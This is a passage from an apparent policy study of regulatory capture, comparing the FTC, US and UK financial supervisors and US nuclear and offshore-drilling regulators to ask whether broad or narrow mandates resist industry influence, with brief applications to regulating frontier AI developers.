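In a larger and more recent comparison, *Mapping ERRA Members Landscape*, Lo Schiavo and Odisharia (2026) found no link between the number of sectors a regulator covers and its legal independence. They surveyed energy regulators in countries from France and Latvia to Pakistan and the Bahamas, and scored 37 of them on an index of formal independence. Rules on appointing and protecting the chair and board make up 40 per cent of the index, decision-making and relations with government 30 per cent, and funding and staff 30 per cent. The number of sectors explained only 0.18 per cent of the variation in scores.

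Scored regulators that also covered a sector outside energy, such as water or telecommunications, were about as likely to be in the most independent group (10 of 17) as those that covered only energy (11 of 20). Latvia's regulator covered eight sectors and scored very high, while some regulators that covered three energy sectors scored lower because they were subordinate to a ministry.

Lo Schiavo and Odisharia conclude that governments should choose a regulator's remit for efficiency and not expect the choice to affect its autonomy. The data support this only for formal autonomy. The index records whether a minister can dismiss the chair, but not whether the regulator lets the electricity company charge too much. A regulator whose chair no minister can remove may still accept whatever the company says about its costs. A simple correlation also doesn't account for differences in wealth, size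 and politics, which could hide an effect in either direction.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that the shift to green energy and digital technology has widened regulators' responsibilities. This may allow researchers to gather better evidence. They could compare the profits that regulators allowed their original industry before and after gaining a new sector, using similar regulators whose responsibilities stayed the same as a control group. They would also need to record whether staff numbers grew along with the responsibilities.

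## Do regulators with wide remits resist better? The Federal Trade Commission and financial supervisors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is much closer than the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to what defenders of broad mandates have in mind. Congress created it in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. It now enforces some 80 statutes that reach almost every part of the American economy, as the Supreme Court noted in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), though banks, airlines and a few other industries remain largely outside its authority. No single industry has dominated the FTC for decades at a time, as the railways arguably dominated the ICC. But its breadth did not protect it in 1980, when many industries together persuaded Congress to cut back its powers.

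### Did large companies shape the early commission?

Some historians think that large companies, or "trusts", shaped the FTC between 1914 and 1929. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Gabriel Kolko argued that the heads of large companies wanted a federal commission that would tell them in advance which practices were legal, because antitrust lawsuits were unpredictable and state laws could be harsher. He also argued that railway leaders had wanted federal regulation.

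G. Cullom Davis put the turning point later in a 1962 article. He wrote that the agency began as a critic of big business and became its friend after 1925, when President Coolidge appointed William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman. Humphrey told a newspaper the next year that the FTC had been a "publicity bureau" for socialist propaganda. After Humphrey joined, the commission settled more cases privately. It also expanded its trade practice conferences, at which the firms in an industry drew up rules of fair competition for the commission to approve.

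Because each industry was writing its own rules, the commission was working like a set of narrow agencies. But the wider change looks more like political control than capture. Coolidge had comfortably won the 1924 election as an openly pro-business candidate, and his appointee, Humphrey, did what Coolidge's voters might have expected. The Supreme Court had already weakened the commission in 1920, when it decided that judges, not the FTC, would ultimately decide which methods of competition were unfair.

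The meatpackers' experience is better evidence of industry influence. At President Wilson's request, the FTC investigated the five largest packers during the First World War and recommended that the government take over their stockyards and refrigerated railway wagons. The packers and their allies in Congress accused the investigators of socialism. In 1921 Congress passed a law to regulate the packers but gave the job to the Department of Agriculture. The packers preferred the department, which was responsible for their own sector, to the FTC, which had a broader remit.

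### The 1969 reports and the commission's recovery

By the 1960s the FTC had a reputation for doing very little. In January 1969 law students working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published a scathing report that described long delays, jobs given out as political favours and a preoccupation with trivial cases. They also noted that the FTC had opened an office in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the district of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget. President Nixon then asked the American Bar Association for a second opinion. Its panel reached much the same conclusion that September, and said there would be no point in keeping the commission unless it improved.

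As the dilution argument would predict, neither report described an agency controlled by one industry. The commission's weakness was that no organised group would notice if it wasted its time, and it attended to the members of Congress who funded it. The economists Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison later found that the commission was more likely to drop cases against firms based in the districts of members who sat on the committees overseeing it (*Antitrust Pork Barrel*, 1982). A broad mandate gives little protection against this kind of influence, because each case concerns one firm and one member of Congress.

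The FTC recovered quickly. Nixon appointed new leaders, including Miles Kirkpatrick, who had chaired the Bar Association's panel. They replaced many senior staff, hired young lawyers and began to demand that advertisers produce evidence for their claims. In 1975 Congress confirmed that the commission could write industry-wide rules against unfair or deceptive practices. It soon began work on rules for undertakers, used-car dealers, opticians and private colleges, among others. This fits Barry Weingast's argument that an agency's decline need not be permanent if politicians can win votes by reviving it.

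### Children's advertising and the 1980 act

In 1978 FTC staff proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. For older children, they proposed banning advertisements for the sugary foods that did most harm to teeth. Cereal makers, sweet manufacturers, toy companies, broadcasters and advertising agencies all stood to lose money, and they campaigned hard against the plan. *The Washington Post*, which was usually friendly to consumer regulation, also criticized it, accusing the FTC in an editorial of trying to be a "national nanny".

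By then the FTC had also provoked many other industries. They complained to Congress, which briefly let the commission's funding lapse in the spring of 1980 and then passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act. The act restricted the commission's general powers, and much of it dealt with particular industries.

| Who had complained | What the FTC had been doing | What the 1980 act did |
|---|---|---|
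| Food, toy, broadcasting and advertising companies | Writing a rule on children's advertising | Stopped it from basing the rule on "unfairness" |
| Funeral directors | Writing a rule on prices and sales practices | Limited what the rule could cover |
| Insurers | Studying the industry | Allowed studies only at the request of a congressional committee |
| Farm cooperatives | Investigating them under antitrust law | Barred action over conduct that another law exempted |
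| The maker of Formica | Trying to cancel its trademark | Barred spending on such attempts |
| Business in general | Writing rules for whole industries | Let the two houses of Congress veto any new rule |

The commission dropped the children's advertising plan in 1981.

The dilution argument assumes that an industry will be reluctant to pay for a campaign whose benefits go mostly to others. Congress avoided this problem by giving several industries their own clauses in a single bill. Only insurers benefited from the insurance clause, and only funeral directors from theirs, so each had a reason to lobby for a bill that also helped the others. The FTC had many opponents because its remit was broad, and the bill united them behind a shared goal.

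The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no ally as strong as the railways had been for the Interstate Commerce Commission. Consumer groups defended the FTC in 1980, and President Carter resisted the harshest versions of the bill, but each consumer had much less at stake than the industries did.

In 1982, Congress used its new veto to block a rule that would have required used-car dealers to tell buyers about serious defects they knew of. The courts struck down the veto the following year. In 1984, the commission, by then led by President Reagan's appointees, issued a rule without the disclosure requirement. The dealers got most of what they wanted, even though the commission regulated nearly every industry.

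### Capture or political control?

The 1980 act only partly fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The industries' campaign plausibly helped cause it, but what the public interest required is less clear. One could reasonably believe that parents should decide what their children watch, or that an unelected commission should not write rules for so much of the economy. The defects rule is a stronger case, because a buyer who does not know about a car's faults is plainly worse off.

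The political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that Congress had controlled the FTC throughout. They compared the commission's choice of cases with the voting records of the senators who oversaw it, and found that the two changed together. In the late 1970s, the senators who had encouraged the commission's activism left the subcommittee and were replaced by less sympathetic ones. On this view, Congress turned against the FTC because the subcommittee's membership had changed, not because the agency had escaped its control.

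Gersen credits this work with starting a school of research on how Congress dominates agencies, but notes that Timothy Muris challenged it in 1986. Muris, who later chaired the FTC, thought its officials had far more freedom than Weingast and Moran believed. Even if Weingast and Moran were right, their evidence would not rule out industry influence. Companies may have helped elect the new senators or persuaded them once they were in office.

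The Federal Trade Commission's experience is probably best described as political control through which industry exerted influence. The commission's broad mandate made it harder for any one industry to win it over, so the industries went to Congress, which could change the commission's powers even if they had won over none of its officials.

### The commission's independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

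Until 2026, Congress had more control over the FTC than the president did. President Roosevelt dismissed Commissioner Humphrey in 1933 over policy differences, and Humphrey's estate sued for the lost salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Congress relied on that decision when it set up dozens of other independent agencies.

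In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, so a president can now dismiss FTC commissioners for any reason. On the same day the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

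Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that agencies shielded from the president are not free of politics and often become more obedient to Congress. The events of 1980 support this, because the commissioners' protection from dismissal did not stop Congress from withholding their funding and rewriting their powers.

Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that presidents already had plenty of influence. They choose the FTC's chair and can put pressure on its budget, and its priorities had shifted noticeably from one administration to the next. In the dissent's view, the old rule prevented a president from using an agency to reward allies and punish enemies. The law still limits each party to three of the five commissioners, but a president can defeat the purpose of that limit by firing everyone from the other party.

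The law firm Weil agrees that the White House had considerable influence over the FTC before the ruling. It suggests that the old protection may mainly have given a voice to commissioners from the party out of power. That voice could help limit capture, because a commissioner who votes against a lenient settlement can publish the reasons, and journalists and members of Congress then learn what the company gained.

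Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, treats protection from dismissal as part of a bundle that also includes fixed terms, clear statutes and appeals to the courts. If one of these weakens, Congress can strengthen others, for example by writing more specific mandates. The FTC's main consumer protection mandate is very broad. It forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices and leaves the commission to decide what those are. This vagueness lets the agency deal with new technologies, but it also gives a great deal of power to anyone who controls the commissioners.

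AI policy provided an early example. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, reports that within days of the ruling the commission released a policy statement on AI that closely followed the administration's agenda. In it, the commission asserted that its founding act could override some state AI laws, but acknowledged that the act does not expressly say so. Some AI companies had also wanted relief from state laws, so the timing alone cannot show whether the companies, the president or the commissioners were behind the statement. The commission's 2026 inquiries into AI companies also suggest that presidential control does not always favour the industry.

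The ruling changes how a broad mandate might protect the FTC, because an industry that wants a favour from the commission can now concentrate on the White House. Presidents answer to voters and donors from every industry, which might dilute each industry's influence much as a broad mandate is supposed to. But a company whose owner is close to the president would have a more direct way to influence the commission than before, however broad the commission's remit.

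### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a very narrow remit. Congress created it in 1989 to charter and supervise thrifts, which are savings banks that must hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. In 2009 it oversaw about 765 thrifts. Its largest, Washington Mutual, had failed in September 2008 with $188 billion in deposits.

The Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees paid by the thrifts it supervised, and larger thrifts paid more. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that Washington Mutual paid at least $30 million a year between 2003 and 2008, or 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue.

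Washington Mutual could have paid its fees to a different supervisor, because American lenders choose their main supervisor when they choose a charter. A lender with a thrift charter answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and one with a national bank charter answered to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A state-chartered bank had both a state and a federal supervisor. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched from a national bank charter to a thrift charter in March 2007. The insurance group AIG had come under the OTS by setting up a small thrift.

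The Senate investigators found that OTS examiners had understood Washington Mutual's problems. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) lists criticisms of the bank's lending that examiners made every year from 2004 to 2008. Over roughly the same period, high-risk loans grew from a third of the bank's home lending to three-quarters. Each year the bank promised to do better and the OTS took no enforcement action. The OTS took its first formal action on 7 September 2008, less than three weeks before the bank closed.

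The agency's specialists found the faults, but their managers did not make the bank fix them, so lack of expertise does not explain this failure. One examiner said that loans for which borrowers merely stated their income should never have been allowed. A policy official at headquarters considered another kind of loan unsafe, and the regional office dismissed the official as a "lone ranger". The examiner in charge of the bank wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging", since the bank was not losing money. This outcome counts most against the case for specialised agencies, because the agency's knowledge of the industry did not reduce the industry's influence.

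Some of the evidence also suggests that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) depended on Washington Mutual for information. The OTS normally kept its own record of the faults it had found and what each thrift had done about them, but at Washington Mutual it came to rely largely on the bank's tracking system.

In 2006 the federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on risky mortgages. Washington Mutual calculated that complying with it would cut its loan volume by a third. During the agencies' negotiations, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had used data from the bank to argue against strict limits. It also gave thrifts longer to comply than other regulators gave their banks. In 2007 the OTS director, John Reich, told staff he was having lunch with Washington Mutual's chief executive, whom he called "my largest constituent."

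The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summarises the Senate findings as a case of regulatory capture. The case is strong by Carpenter and Moss's standard, at least on the mortgage guidance. The agency had a duty to the public to keep thrifts safe, its delay was a shift away from that duty, and Washington Mutual was clearly trying to avoid the limits. But the legal climate and the agency's own beliefs also favoured leniency. Reich's predecessor had posed for photographers with a chainsaw next to a pile of regulations, and both men were appointed by a president who wanted less regulation. The agency's stated mission included encouraging a competitive thrift industry as well as a safe one. Some of its leniency might have occurred even if Washington Mutual had asked for nothing.

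Washington Mutual had a second regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at banks and thrifts and would have had to pay if the bank's failure had left insured depositors short. The FDIC's insurance fund held about $45 billion, against the bank's $300 billion in assets. FDIC staff asked to take part in examining the bank and to see its loan files. From 2006 the OTS refused to let them join its examinations, denied their examiner access to data and for several months would not give the examiner a desk at the bank. In September 2008 the FDIC lowered its rating of the bank without waiting for the OTS, which lowered its own rating the same day.

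The FDIC was also a specialised financial regulator working under the same president, but unlike the OTS, it stood to lose money if the bank failed. This suggests that having two regulators has a benefit besides the one in Laffont and Martimort's model, because a regulator with different incentives may speak up. But the benefit was small here because the OTS controlled access to the bank, and the FDIC did not use its own powers until very late. A joint report by the two agencies' inspectors general found shortcomings in both.

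Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and gave most of its work to the Comptroller of the Currency.

### The UK Financial Services Authority

In Britain, by contrast, the Labour government merged nine regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA) after 1997. By 2001 the FSA supervised banks, insurers, stockbrokers and investment firms, and it later added mortgage and insurance brokers. Its remit covered almost all of finance, and thousands of firms funded it through levies. British banks had no softer domestic supervisor to choose.

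The FSA still failed in its supervision of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had grown quickly by borrowing in financial markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. When those markets froze in August 2007, the bank ran short of cash. In September its customers queued to withdraw their money, in the first run on a large British bank since the nineteenth century. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

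The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in *The Run on the Rock* (2008) that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had failed systematically in its duty to supervise Northern Rock. In March 2008, the FSA's own auditors found that supervisors had held only eight meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007, five of them on the same day. Managers had set a three-year gap between full assessments, the longest possible, and supervisors had not given the bank a programme for reducing its risks. Responsibility for the bank had passed between several department heads, and for part of the time it had belonged to departments that mainly supervised insurers.

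This last finding is close to what critics of broad mandates would predict. A bank with an unusual business model was supervised by officials who worked mainly on another industry. The *Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, described a similar problem across the agency. Before the crisis, the FSA had concentrated too much on how firms treated their customers and too little on whether they might collapse. Work with visible results had crowded out other work, as it had at the American agencies that Carrigan and Poole describe.

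Politicians had also pressed the FSA to go easy on firms. Tony Blair, then prime minister, said in 2005 that respectable companies saw the FSA as a serious obstacle to doing business, and the regulator's chairman at the time wrote to him to object. Turner told the Treasury Committee in 2009 that politicians had kept asking why the FSA was so heavy-handed, rather than whether it was looking closely enough at banks' business models. The FSA's 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland said that the FSA would probably have met strong opposition from firms and politicians if it had tried to impose much tougher rules before the crisis.

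Turner and the FSA had an interest in spreading the blame, but Blair's speech is on the public record. It is less clear how far the banks were responsible for ministers' views. The banks asked ministers for light regulation, but ministers also had their own reasons to want it. Financial firms paid a great deal of tax, and ministers wanted London to compete with New York. They had written into law a requirement that the FSA consider Britain's competitive position when it made decisions.

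The FSA oversaw more varied industries than the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and truckers, but its broad remit offered no protection here because banks, insurers and brokers all preferred light regulation. Few of them stood to gain from stricter supervision of Northern Rock, even though they later paid part of the cost when banks failed.

The government split the FSA in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, took over the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. Ministers gave two main reasons. First, one regulator had been responsible for everything from the stability of global investment banks to the sales methods of small financial advisers, which needed different skills and attitudes. Second, none of the FSA, the Bank and the Treasury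 had been clearly in charge of risks to the financial system as a whole.

The split was mainly by purpose. Both new bodies deal with banks and insurers, so each still covers several industries. The official diagnosis is therefore stronger evidence against giving one regulator several purposes than against having it cover several industries.

### State and federal bank examiners

Washington Mutual and Northern Rock are two cases, both famous because they failed. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, provides much better evidence on leniency. It covers American banks from the mid-1990s to the aftermath of the crisis.

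Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same bank within a year or two. A simple comparison of tough and lenient regulators would be misleading, because weak banks might choose lenient ones. State-chartered banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. For many of these banks, the two take turns carrying out the main examination on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank can't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come when it is in trouble.

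Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners tended to raise the ratings again when they next examined the same banks. The difference affected how banks behaved. Under federal supervision, they reported more bad loans and lower profits, and they held more capital against losses.

The leniency seems to have done harm. In states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay the government aid they received in the crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings because states differ in many ways, and the rotation does not adjust for that.

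The federal examiners in the study had a wider remit only in geography, though the study is sometimes read as evidence that regulators with wider remits are tougher. State banking departments often cover more kinds of firm than the FDIC does, including credit unions, mortgage brokers and payday lenders. Specialisation did not make the federal examiners more lenient. If anything, the study suggests that distance from local interests matters more than the number of industries a regulator covers.

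It also does not establish capture. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap partly to state examiners giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. A state official who hesitates to downgrade a bank during a local recession may want to protect borrowers and jobs as much as the bank. The study found no support for explanations based on examiners' self-interest, including hopes of a later job in banking.

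### What differed apart from breadth

The financial cases do not show that either a narrow or a broad mandate protects better against capture. A narrow supervisor and a broad one were both lenient, and both failed in the same crisis. They also differed in funding, power over firms and political environment, and these differences explain their conduct at least as much as the breadth of their mandates does.

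| Regulator | Industries covered | Main source of income | Could a firm switch to another regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Most of the economy | Congress | Rarely, though Congress could exempt it |
| OTS | Thrifts | Fees from thrifts, 12–15 per cent of them from one | Yes, by changing its charter |
| FSA | Nearly all of finance | Levies on thousands of firms | Only by moving business abroad |
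| FDIC | Insured banks and thrifts | Insurance premiums | Not while it had insured deposits |

Industry money alone does not explain leniency. The OTS, the FSA and the FDIC all depended on it, and the FDIC pushed hardest for action on Washington Mutual. Fees are more dangerous when one firm pays a large share and can switch regulators. In a 2014 study, Federal Reserve economist Marcelo Rezende found that banks that changed charters tended to receive better ratings from their new supervisors. These banks also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests that the better ratings were undeserved.

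A broad mandate can help a regulator funded by fees, because more firms share its costs. If six frontier developers split the cost of a specialised AI regulator equally, each would pay about 17 per cent, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid of its regulator's costs. A regulator that also charged banks, hospitals and software companies would depend much less on any one developer. But funding the regulator from general taxation would remove its dependence on developers' fees without widening its mandate.

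The freedom to choose a regulator is harder to defend. Dean Ball's plan would give frontier developers much the same freedom and rely on the threat of revoking a lenient overseer's licence to keep standards up. The OTS faced a similar threat, since Congress could abolish it if it failed, but Congress did so only after the thrifts had collapsed. A government could keep competing overseers and still avoid much of this risk by assigning them to developers in rotation, as American regulators do with state-chartered banks.

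Rotation and independent funding would not have helped the FSA much. No bank could threaten to leave it for another British regulator, and no single firm dominated its income, yet it gave way to a view of regulation that ministers and the whole financial industry shared. The FTC had a stronger mandate and members the president could not dismiss, but Congress still weakened it. A broad mandate makes it harder for one industry to win over a regulator, but it also gives the regulator more opponents, and elected politicians can side with them.

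## Does combining promotion with safety cause capture? The Atomic Energy Commission and offshore drilling

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) dealt with a single industry, but Congress told it both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. Its mandate was therefore broad in purpose, whereas the Interstate Commerce Commission's became broad by adding industries. Many people blamed the AEC's leniency on its combination of promotion and safety. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974, and the Interior Department made a similar change for offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. By late 2026, the offshore drilling separation had been partly reversed and the nuclear one was much weaker.

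### An agency that had to create its industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the AEC to take over the wartime bomb programme from the army. The government kept a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, so there was no private industry to regulate. A second act, in 1954, let companies own reactors under licence. The AEC then had to make weapons, encourage civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers.

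Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each house. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills directly to both chambers. The law also required the AEC to keep the committee fully informed, so members could influence decisions before the AEC made them. Most of the committee's leaders strongly supported nuclear power.

This looks like an iron triangle, except that at first the industry was the least eager of the three parties. Electricity companies doubted that reactors would be profitable and feared that an accident would ruin them. The AEC offered subsidies for demonstration plants, and in 1957 Congress limited companies' liability for accidents. Leniency in these years is hard to call capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because companies hardly needed to push officials who were trying to create a nuclear industry.

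The conflict between the AEC's duties was visible in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, said too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and withheld the panel's report. The joint committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, objected, and in 1957 Congress gave the panel a permanent legal basis and made its reports on reactor applications public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

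### The dispute over emergency cooling

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, emergency pumps would have to flood the core before the fuel melted. By the mid-1960s, companies were ordering reactors so large that engineers could no longer be sure a containment building would hold a melted core, which meant that safety depended on the emergency cooling.

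Nobody had tested such a system at full scale. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho simulated a broken pipe on a small model, and most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. J. Samuel Walker, the official historian of the AEC's successor, wrote in *Containing the Atom* (1992) that the AEC hoped to settle the problem without a public argument that might delay new reactors.

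Two specialists on the AEC's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, advised in June 1971 that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling systems well enough to base licences on it. The AEC issued interim standards later that month and kept licensing reactors. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists pressed for public hearings, which opened in January 1972 and lasted about 125 days. Under questioning, experts from the AEC's staff and laboratories described doubts that its official testimony had played down.

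The way the AEC funded research made such doubts harder to resolve. Since 1961 its regulatory staff had had their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners. But the division that developed reactors controlled the money for safety research, so regulators had to ask it for the tests they wanted. The division's head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor that the AEC was promoting.

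Officials also worried about what a strict decision would do to the industry. In 1972 a senior safety adviser, Steven Hanauer, suggested that the AEC stop approving a type of containment used in several manufacturers' designs. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, found the idea somewhat attractive but replied that reversing accepted policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". Hendrie may have been right about the consequences, but an official responsible only for safety would have had less reason to consider them.

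The AEC tightened its cooling standards at the end of 1973. Large-scale tests later showed that emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations assumed, so the AEC's optimism was largely justified. But it had licensed reactors before it had that evidence, and had discouraged the people who asked for it. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, later recalled that Chet Holifield, a long-serving leader of the joint committee, had told him that anyone so concerned about reactor safety should perhaps leave nuclear energy.

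Reactor manufacturers also argued against strict standards, so industry influence contributed to the leniency. But officials and members of Congress had wanted nuclear power to succeed since before there was much of an industry. The AEC's mixed purposes could produce the same leniency as capture with little pressure from industry.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission before 2024

Critics of the AEC wanted a tougher regulator, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted one that would license plants faster. Both could support splitting the agency, which Congress voted to do in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January to regulate civilian nuclear power. Weapons and reactor development went to a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy.

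The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC together and kept many of their habits. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC knew about the incident but did not make sure that operators at other plants learned from it. In March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the core melted.

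President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It reported that October that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of those already running. Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave their chairman more power.

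The NRC then imposed many new requirements, but it is unclear whether the split was the reason. The accident might have made an undivided AEC stricter too.

Another incident at Davis-Besse shows that a regulator with no duty to promote an industry can still protect that industry's finances. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the plant's reactor and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. This decision comes closer to capture than most of what the AEC did, because the owner had asked for more time and the NRC gave way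 on a specific safety question.

Industry fees are another possible source of influence. Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. This is less risky than the Office of Thrift Supervision's arrangement, because Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, and until recently the owner of a commercial reactor had no other regulator to choose. Applicants pay for reviews by the hour and have complained that this gives the NRC little reason to hurry, which is the opposite of what one would expect if fees led to capture.

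### How promotion returned

Supporters of nuclear power had a serious argument against a regulator responsible only for safety. People blame such a regulator for accidents, but rarely for a safe reactor that was never built, even though the coal plant that runs instead may kill people through air pollution. Its officials therefore have good reason to delay approval by asking for more studies.

Congress accepted part of this argument in the ADVANCE Act, a bill with support from both parties that President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, includes "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. This gives the NRC a second goal to weigh against caution, though the agency does not have to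 find customers for reactors, as the AEC in effect did.

President Trump went much further. In February 2025 he required independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise all its regulations, decide on reactor applications within 18 months and consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as an instruction to refocus on encouraging new nuclear development.

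The White House also changed who ran the agency. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025, and that the NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff within a year. Officials from the Department of Energy, whose job is to promote nuclear technology, joined a board that steers the NRC's reforms. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. In 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had spoken at a meeting of the NRC "rubber-stamping" reactors that other departments had approved. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs together.

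The rule changes are large. A September 2026 letter to the NRC, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), counts 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds. Other changes are already final:

- Companies may support an application for a commercial reactor with test data from Energy or War Department projects. They must still meet the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
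- Most hearings on disputed applications should finish in about a year and the simplest in six months. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that they often used to take several years.
- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose report the AEC withheld in 1956, will concentrate on novel designs and other significant safety issues. Its chairman supports the change, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

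None of this proves that reactors have become less safe. Some of the old procedures were slow for no good reason, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has rejected claims that the agency is under attack. Judi Greenwald, who runs a think tank that favours new reactors, told Camacho that the NRC was already getting faster before the White House intervened. White House review has also caused delays. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still awaiting approval the following February.

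The public now finds it harder to see whether safety doubts are being played down, as they were in the early 1970s. NRC commissioners used to explain their votes on rules in writing. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff. One participant expected the public to see only the proposed and final versions of rules in future. Another said Hanson's dismissal had had a chilling effect throughout the agency. Since then, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission has made NRC commissioners' legal protection from dismissal look very weak.

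Political control explains more of this than capture does, since the president ordered the changes openly. But part of the industry wanted them. Venture capitalists and allies of Trump had campaigned against the NRC, and a participant in the discussion that Bowen and Ponangi summarise said certain start-ups and their backers were behind the May 2025 orders. The participant thought three companies further along in licensing, TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos, were happy with the NRC. If the participant is right, some firms may have used the White House to change a regulator that others in their industry were content with.

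The Energy Department has also begun to authorise some new reactors itself, which would weaken the NRC even if the NRC's own standards stayed the same. One former official warned that applicants could end up choosing their regulator, which American lenders can already do.

The 1974 separation partly worked for about 50 years. It gave safety officials their own research budget and removed any duty to help the industry grow, but it did not stop them from sympathising with plant owners. The NRC is still legally separate from the Energy Department, but by late 2026 the department, which promotes nuclear power, was involved in running the agency that regulates it.

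### Carrigan's defence of the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and spilling about 4.9 million barrels of oil, many people blamed the disaster on this combination of duties. Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, thinks they were largely wrong.

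Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* traces the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to a failure to collect all the oil royalties owed to the government. Until 1982, the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected royalties through 11 regional offices. An official commission found that the Survey treated this work as secondary and lost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt moved royalty collection to the newly created MMS. The new agency's revenue staff worked in Colorado and its offshore staff mostly near the Gulf, under different associate directors. Very few officials dealt with both revenue and offshore matters.

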